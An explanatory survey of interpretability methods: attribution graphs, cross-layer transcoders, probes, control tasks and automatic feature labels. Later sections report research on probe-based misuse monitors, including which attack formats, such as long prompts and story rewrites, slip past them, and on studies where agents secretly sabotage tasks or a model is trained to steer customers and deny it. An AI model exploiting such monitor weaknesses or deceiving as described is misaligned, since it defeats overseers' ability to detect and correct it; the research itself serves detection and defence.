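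In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. Some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced nearly the same picture afterwards, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that, for reasonably flexible models, a class of methods that includes integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about a model's behaviour. The function f gives an idea of why, since integrated gradients credits x with 1 at x = 2, where a small change to x does not affect the output.

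Attributions are therefore more useful when we state which changes they should predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and limits the family to changes that training prepared the model for. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies a similar test to SAE features. The paper removes or strengthens a feature and compares the language model's behaviour with its behaviour on the unedited SAE reconstruction, so reconstruction error does not count as an effect of the feature.

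Different explanations can pass such a test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined neural networks that plan delivery routes. In one network, disturbing the location with the highest attribution changed the next decision in 47% of steps, compared with 27% when the network had random weights. Gradients, integrated gradients and the related method DeepLIFT scored within 0.02 of each other on this test, although they highlighted different kinds of input.

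### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs instead handle nonlinearity by replacing the model with a stand-in that is almost linear on one prompt. The method in *Circuit Tracing* can be described in five steps, each of which makes something easier to read but leaves something out.

The first step replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. If f_k is the sparse code at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

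y′_ℓ = W_1→ℓ f_1 + W_2→ℓ f_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ f_ℓ

Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's largest transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 22%. For an 18-layer research model, the largest had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%. When the 18-layer model's transcoder replaced its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the match rate.

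A cross-layer transcoder's features write to many layers, which makes the graph shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path through only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features in the first layer. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism, much as Lange and colleagues' lookup table left out the second step of their two-layer network.

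The second step freezes attention and normalisation. An attention head scores each earlier token against the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies information from the tokens in those proportions. The researchers record these weights and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations on the prompt, then hold both fixed. Copying is then linear, because a head that gives a token a weight of 0.3 always passes on 0.3 times what it reads there. A reader can follow information from an earlier token to the current one, but the graph no longer explains why the head attended to the earlier token.

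On some prompts, this omission removes the part that matters. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it found the right name to copy. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

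The third step adds error nodes. For each layer and token, the researchers subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's true output and add the difference back as a constant. The stand-in then reproduces every activation and the final answer on this prompt exactly. But error nodes have no inputs or labels, so researchers can't trace a cause back past them. In one case, a user wrote a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what led to the refusal.

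The fourth step computes the edges. As with ordinary transcoders, the edge from feature s to a later feature t is the activity of s times a weight:

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where w_s→t adds up all the linear paths between them, including those through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. The sum needs no baseline and no averaging, because the only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds.

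Those thresholds bring back the difficulty with f(x). Suppose ReLU(1 − x) is a feature. At x = 2 it is inactive, so a graph of active features would contain no path from x to the output, even though x switched the feature off. The same thing happens in Claude Haiku 3.5, which has "can't answer" features that become inactive when the model recognises a name. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Mazur and colleagues, working on image models, trace a feature's score before the threshold. This lets them ask why a feature stayed off, but only if they already have that feature in mind.

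The fifth step prunes the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For a prompt in which the model completed an acronym, 55 nodes remained. The researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough. In another acronym prompt, they merged three features for the word "digital", since all that mattered was that it starts with D. A person can read the resulting diagram in a minute or two, but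 it omits many small contributions and depends on the researchers' judgement about which differences matter.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the average fraction of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the answer that traces back along whole paths to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes.

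Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. The completeness score is a weighted average of the error-free fractions of each node's input. The answer has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 0.78. Replacement scores are lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 90% of the input to every node were free of errors, only 59% would be error-free after five steps.

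For one example prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give averages over 100 prompts for the open model Qwen3-8B. They compared four cross-layer transcoders that differ in how they choose the active features:

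| How the transcoder chooses features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Highest scores within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Highest scores across a batch, then fixed thresholds | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

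Even in the best case, nearly 40% of the influence on the answer started from error nodes. The JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction but the second-best scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which create more paths that bypass the error nodes. Adding features can therefore raise a graph's score while giving a person more to read. At the extreme, Shabalin and Piotrowski point out, the model's own complete MLPs would have a replacement score of 1, although nobody could read a graph of all their neurons.

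### An exact match on one prompt

Neither score measures whether the original model works as the graph describes. The exact match between the stand-in and the model does not show this either, because the error nodes would produce that match with any transcoder. If every feature were useless, the errors would be larger, but the match would still be exact.

Suppose a layer computes x² and the input is 3, so the true output is 9. A substitute that computes 2x gives 6, and an error node adds the missing 3. A substitute that computes 5x gives 15, and its error node adds −6. Both now match the layer's output, but the first attributes 6 to the input and the second attributes 15. Their outputs differ only when the input changes. At x = 4 the true output is 16, but the substitutes give 11 and 14 because their errors stay fixed.

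*Circuit Tracing* ran such a test by making the same change inside the stand-in and the 18-layer model, with attention frozen in both, and comparing the responses. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, seemed slightly less faithful on this measure.

The links between individual features did better. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They caution that such tests can be easier to pass than they look. A direct edge is a linear effect of one feature's decoder direction on another's encoder row, so an intervention with attention frozen is almost bound to reproduce it. Indirect effects are the informative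 cases. If the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but C and the word will change as expected only if the original model also has the later links.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested a chain of this kind. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin". The model might first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

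The attribution graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that promote the word "Austin". Another path ran from features for the word "capital" to features that promote naming a capital, and then to "Austin". A shortcut also bypassed Texas. At this point the two-step account was only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the stand-in rather than the original model.

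After settling the labels and groups, the researchers intervened on the original model. They first suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the ones for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

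They then made a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence for the intermediate step. The prompt still contained "Dallas", and the transcoder did not determine how the rest of the model responded to the swap. If the two-step path had existed only in the stand-in, the model would probably have answered something else. Šekrst and Geld, who use this experiment as their standard, note that the swapped features still belong to the transcoder. The result shows that these directions carry information about the state, but not that the model itself divides the information in the same way. The California features may also both represent the state and promote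 "Sacramento" directly. Making the same swap in a different question about the state would help separate these roles.

Other predictions have been less accurate. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph in *Circuit Tracing* had one path for the answer's last digit and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit while keeping the rest. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, and suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

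The published cases were also selected from a larger set of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Why attention goes where it does

Four months after publishing the original method, Anthropic's researchers extended the graphs to attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head's score for a pair of tokens multiplies information from one token by information from the other. If q_i is the activity of feature i on the token that is attending, and k_j is the activity of feature j on the token it might attend to, the main part of the score is

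Σ q_i × k_j × w_ij

summed over every pair of features. With activities of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5, a pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is off, the pair adds nothing. As with the product terms in PolySAE, each contribution belongs to a pair of features, and 100 active features on each token would give 10,000 pairs. The researchers list the largest ones.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only when calculating those heads' scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads favoured tokens with "correct answer" features, and the researchers confirmed the role of these features by suppressing them on option B and adding them to the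 other options. They still could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

The method also showed that when the model confirmed that bananas are yellow, some heads responded directly to a match between "banana" and "yellow", and others responded to a mismatch. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour and then compare it with the one in the question.

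This extension loses some of what made the earlier graphs easy to interpret. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of attention heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer and traced influence only from one layer to the next. But SAEs do not replace the MLPs, so the edges through each MLP are gradients again and may hold only very close to the prompt. The method also explains a head's attention scores but not its final attention weights, which depend on the scores of all the tokens. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and the researchers have to look for such cases by hand.

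Other work addresses the same problem without building full graphs. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the small sets of directions through which earlier parts of the model influence where a head attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into readable components and reports how much of each score they leave unexplained, which is useful for the same reason as an error node.

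### Testing the indirect links

The simplest way to test a graph is to remove the features it includes and compare the effect with that of removing random ones. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) did this and found that removing the selected features and paths changed the model's output much more. This shows that the graph includes parts that matter, but random features are a weak baseline, and the result does not show that the parts are connected as the graph describes.

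Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested the connections more directly. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". In the graphs for the largest model they traced, which has 14 billion parameters, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Removing the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five often corrected it, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when "a" was the right answer, perhaps because the models default to the more common word.

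The "accountant" features might have promoted "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened them again while holding all the other features fixed, which blocks any indirect effect. The benefit largely disappeared, and the change did harm as often as it helped. So the planning features worked mainly through other features, as the graphs had indicated. *Circuit Tracing* identifies this kind of indirect link as the real test. However, the edges are still exact only for the attention pattern and normalisation on each prompt.

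Hanna and Ameisen also explain why they did not rely on the simpler evidence used in earlier studies, which concluded that models plan because a classifier could predict later words from their activations. A model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 would be just as predictable without needing to plan anything.

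## Probes, which have no decoder

The classifiers in those planning studies were probes. A probe is a small network that predicts one chosen property from a model's activations. Researchers label a set of activations, for example as "honest" or "deceptive", and train the network to predict the label. Its output is a single score. A probe has no dictionary and isn't trained to reconstruct the activation, so it takes little compute. But it also has no equivalent of an SAE's reconstruction error, which lets researchers check how much of the activation the SAE's features have missed.

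### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

score = w·x + b

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

If w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (3, 1.2) gets a score of 6 − 1.2 − 1 = 3.8 and a probability of 0.98. The weights define one direction, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it.

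An MLP probe puts a layer of neurons in between:

score = v·ReLU(Wx + c) + b

The effect of one number in the activation can now depend on the others.

A conversation has one activation per token, so a probe that judges the whole conversation also has to combine tokens. The simplest way is to average the token scores. An attention probe instead learns a vector q that decides how much each token counts:

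α_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ exp(q·x_i)

score = Σ α_j (v·x_j)

Suppose two tokens have values v·x of 4 and −1. A plain average gives 1.5. If q·x is 2 for the first token and 0 for the second, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the score is 3.4. Each token's value is linear, but its weight depends on all the tokens, so the probe as a whole is nonlinear.

### Reading a property or computing it

Suppose an activation stores two bits along separate directions. The first, a, is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. The second, b, is 1 if the model has called the statement true and 0 if it has called it false. The model's answer is wrong when a and b differ, that is, when their exclusive-or is 1.

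No linear probe can read this property from the two bits. Its score would be pa + qb + c, and it would have to be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the two scores that should be positive gives p + q + 2c. Adding the two that should be negative also gives p + q + 2c, and the same number can't be both. An MLP probe needs only two neurons:

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

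This gives 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 − 2 = 0 for (1, 1).

The MLP probe is right every time, but the model may never have compared the two bits. It might use a for one purpose and b for another, and the only place where anything compares them would be inside the probe. If a later layer did compare them and wrote the result along a direction of its own, a linear probe could usually read it there. (Superposition can prevent this, because a property may be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.)

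Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy might then reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model computed.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang tested probes by training the same kind of probe on labels that the model cannot have represented. They used ELMo, an early language model, and probes that assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

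A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. An MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was 0.1 points better on the real tags but much better at memorising. With ten hidden neurons, the MLP scored 97.2% and 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second, so the first layer's lead may come from easier access to the identity of each word.

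*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how Hewitt and Liang built their control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution only memorises each word's tag, which makes the control unlike any real linguistic task.

An MLP probe with two hidden neurons could not memorise random tags for thousands of words, so it would have high selectivity, but it could still compute an exclusive-or that the model does not. A control task can rule out memorisation, but showing that the model itself uses a property requires an intervention.

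Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer when patched into the model. Earlier states recovered the answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this second control.

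### What no decoder could read

When a probe fails, the property may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the probe cannot read. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared several ways of reading the same activations. He gave six language models 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, for 72 combinations of model and task. For each combination, he computed a function vector, the average difference between activations with and without worked examples in the prompt. Adding this vector to an activation can make the model perform the task without examples.

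Nadaf then tested whether three methods could read the correct answer from the model's activations without steering. The logit lens applies the model's own final output step to an earlier layer and needs no training. The tuned lens applies the same step after rescaling and shifting each number in the activation, using corrections learned for that layer. The third method was an MLP probe with a control task. A method succeeded if the answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time, and the MLP also had to beat its control by at least five percentage points.

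| Simplest reader that found the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

(The tally counts one combination under both the tuned lens and the MLP, and leaves out one where both the logit lens and steering failed.) Steering still worked in the last five combinations. The MLP succeeded most clearly on the first-letter task with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, where it found the answer 91% of the time, compared with 35% for its control and 8% for each lens.

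An auditor using only the logit lens would have wrongly concluded that Gemma's activations held no information about the first letter. The five remaining failures may also be cases where the information is present but undetected, since a stronger probe or more data could still succeed. Each task had fewer than 100 words, and the MLP trained on about four-fifths of them. Three of the five failures involved naming an object's colour. The MLP found the colour more than 80% of the time, but its control did at least as well, because a list of ten colours covers most of the common ones. Without the control, Nadaf would have reported six false successes on this task. But a control that scores 88% or more also leaves almost no room for the test to detect a real success.

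The answers may also have been absent from the activations that the study tested. It applied the readers to unsteered activations, whereas a function vector works best when added at an early layer. The vector may specify the task, leaving later layers to compute an answer that did not exist before. The scoring also favored steering, which counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens. That is easy when the answer is one letter, while the lenses had to rank one particular token. So the study is better evidence that readers differ than that steering works through states no reader can detect. A failed probe rules out very little beyond what that probe could have learned from that data at that layer.

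### Reading the weights

The opposite error is to assume that a model uses whatever a probe can read. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a linear truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They made the probe's weights readable with an SAE. If feature i has activity f_i and direction d_i, the probe's score is approximately

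Σ f_i (w·d_i)

so w·d_i shows how strongly the probe responds to each unit of that feature. They ranked the features by this number, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which explains some of this difference. The difference also narrowed, to 12% against 8.5%, when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

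A reader who saw only the labels of the probe's top features would therefore learn what the probe responds to, but not what drives the model. A feature's weight also doesn't reflect how often the feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by their contribution to the score, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the features with the largest weights.

### Probes on SAE features

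A researcher can train a probe on an SAE's code instead of translating the probe's weights afterwards. Each input to the probe then has a label, and if a few features carry the property, the probe might also need less data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested on 113 classification datasets whether a practitioner who chose the best method on validation data would do better with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets and done slightly worse on average. SAE probes brought no average improvement when data was scarce or one class was rare, and they didn't beat logistic regression on raw activations when class labels were noisy.

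They often did worse on unfamiliar data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) On French text, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase.

The labels did help the researchers find problems in the data. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, the best feature fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts turned out to end with a full stop more often. Another feature exposed sentences that were wrongly marked as correct in a standard grammar dataset. But the researchers also found both problems with ordinary logistic regression, by looking at the texts it scored highest.

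Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that an earlier Anthropic comparison slightly favoured SAE probes because its baseline was too weak. In their own tests, SAE probes that could use every token beat raw probes that could use only the last one on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the raw probes could use attention over all the tokens.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame badly learned dictionaries for such results. On the small model Pythia-70M, their slower search for codes was the only unsupervised method that beat probes on raw activations. A better dictionary might reverse the result, but for now a practitioner who only needs a score has little reason to train an SAE first.

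### Monitors on real traffic

AI companies have begun using probes to detect misuse. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that, for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a linear probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

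In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with an attack inserted among ordinary code. They also tested the probes on known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

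| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
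| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The two averaging probes, in the first and third rows, look usable on short attacks but are nearly useless on long ones, because averaging dilutes the signal. If 20 tokens of an attack each score 10 and 900,000 other tokens each score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score over short windows avoids this, but a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of windows, and any harmless one could score highly. The second probe in the table catches nearly all the long attacks but flags 13.6% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected the fourth for further work. Training an attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem, but required 22 times the resources.

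The second row also shows that a linear probe can detect long attacks if it combines tokens differently. The nonlinear parts of the selected probe mainly improved the balance between misses and false alarms. The probe still missed over 40% of the attacks written as stories, so these parts did not make it robust to every kind of new data.

Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe linear but gave it more input. Their system at Anthropic is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes, smoothing the score over recent tokens. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks it. In earlier tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe that used every layer missed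 about 1.4% of attacks by people whose attempts were not in its training data, and probes that used fewer layers did worse.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Anthropic later relied on probes to monitor cyber misuse of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 3*, a summary of part of that model's system card.

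Monitoring the model's own conduct is at an earlier stage. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether the model had said something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on coding agents, some of which had instructions to do a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores after the answer "No" with their scores after "Yes".

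At a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe for each agent caught more sabotage than a language model reading the agent's actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues set that threshold on the test data itself, which may slightly inflate all the detectors' scores. On most of the larger models, linear and nonlinear probes were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. But on Kimi K3, the linear probe scored 0.89, the MLP scored 0.94, and two probes that combined information across layers and tokens scored 0.98. More complex probes are therefore sometimes much better, and a developer would have to test them on each model.

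### A million conversations

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flags would be correct.

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only ten true flags. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose their threshold.

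Adding a second classifier helps more. If it also catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it flags 81 of the 90 harmful conversations it receives and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags are then correct, but the system misses nine more attacks. Real errors are not fully independent, though Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a fine-tuned classifier's scores than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by using the probe's result when its score was extreme and sending the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide.

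The problem is worse for agents because a monitor scores them at every step. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step and independent errors, about 40% of harmless 50-step runs would contain at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives remain an obstacle to deployment.

### Whether anyone needs to read the weights

One argument for leaving a probe's weights unread is that anyone can check how often its flags are right without examining them. A flag means that a conversation resembles the harmful examples closely enough to pass a threshold. The usual alternative, a language model that classifies text, has billions of unreadable weights. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, to design probes. Late in the search it produced programs with comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", yet one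 of its designs performed about as well as the probe they had selected. Rejecting that design because it is obscure would not make the monitor safer.

The counterargument is that test data covers only the changes somebody thought to test. The averaging probes looked good until they were used on long prompts, and the next failure may involve a kind of input that nobody has collected. Attackers will also search for such inputs. Someone who knew that the "living room" feature responded only to English could have predicted its failure in French without any French data. Similarly, someone who could read a probe's weights might find that it relies on a shortcut before the shortcut causes harm.

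This is a real advantage, but current methods deliver little of it. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank a probe's features by relevance and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. They also found the punctuation shortcut by running the probe on 2.8 million tokens of varied text and looking at where it scored highest. That inspection doesn't require reading any weights and works on a probe of any complexity.

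For a monitor that only flags conversations, the labels, the test data and the threshold need to be legible, but the weights probably do not. Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also requires a large test set with very few wrong labels. A rate of 0.009% takes far more than 10,000 harmless conversations to confirm, because a probe with that rate would raise only about one false alarm in 10,000. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset are wrong, which is too many for a test set meant to confirm such a low rate.

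The meaning of the label matters just as much. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of those denials as false, with 2% false alarms. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when the model was talking to free-tier users, with whom it had learned to behave normally. They suggest the model's free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case the probe is right. But an auditor who took an unflagged denial to mean that the model has no hidden goal would still be wrong.

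## Labels written for features

Researchers who train a probe choose a label first, such as deception, and then collect examples of it. With an SAE or a transcoder, they label the features after training, because the sparse code gives only each active feature's number and activation, such as feature 4,096 at 1.5.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

People can label a few hundred features by hand, but not millions. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the task by using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open version for SAE features.

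The researchers first run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show a language model 40 short passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a label that describes the pattern. Another language model call, the scorer, receives the label and some new passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. Finally, the researchers compare these predictions with the feature's real activity.

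The scorer's task can take several forms. In detection, it judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones where the feature is active. In simulation, OpenAI's original method, it predicts how active the feature is at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values.

Suppose the scorer reads 20 passages, of which 10 activate the feature. It picks out 10 passages and is right about 8 of them. Precision is the share of its picks that are right, 8/10. Recall is the share of activating passages that it found, also 8/10. The F1 score combines the two:

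F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.8

A scorer that picked all 20 passages without using the label would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The even mix of passages also inflates the label's score. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical SAE feature activates in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so on ordinary text a scorer with the same error rates would raise mostly false alarms, as would a monitor looking for rare misuse.

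### When the label names a correlate

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) checked automatic labels for features of Llama 3.1-8B. A feature labeled "references to coffee" fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature also fired on "morsel" and "morals", and a feature for exposure to hazards fired on photographic exposure.

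Suppose the 20 passages in the F1 example are café reviews, where "coff" appears only in "coffee". The labels "the word coffee" and "the letters coff" then pick out the same passages, so both can score 0.8. If the test passages are instead funeral notices, and all 10 activating passages contain "coffin", the first label matches none of them and its F1 score falls to 0, while the second does as well as before. OpenAI warned that its own labels could likewise do very poorly on unfamiliar text because they only describe a correlation.

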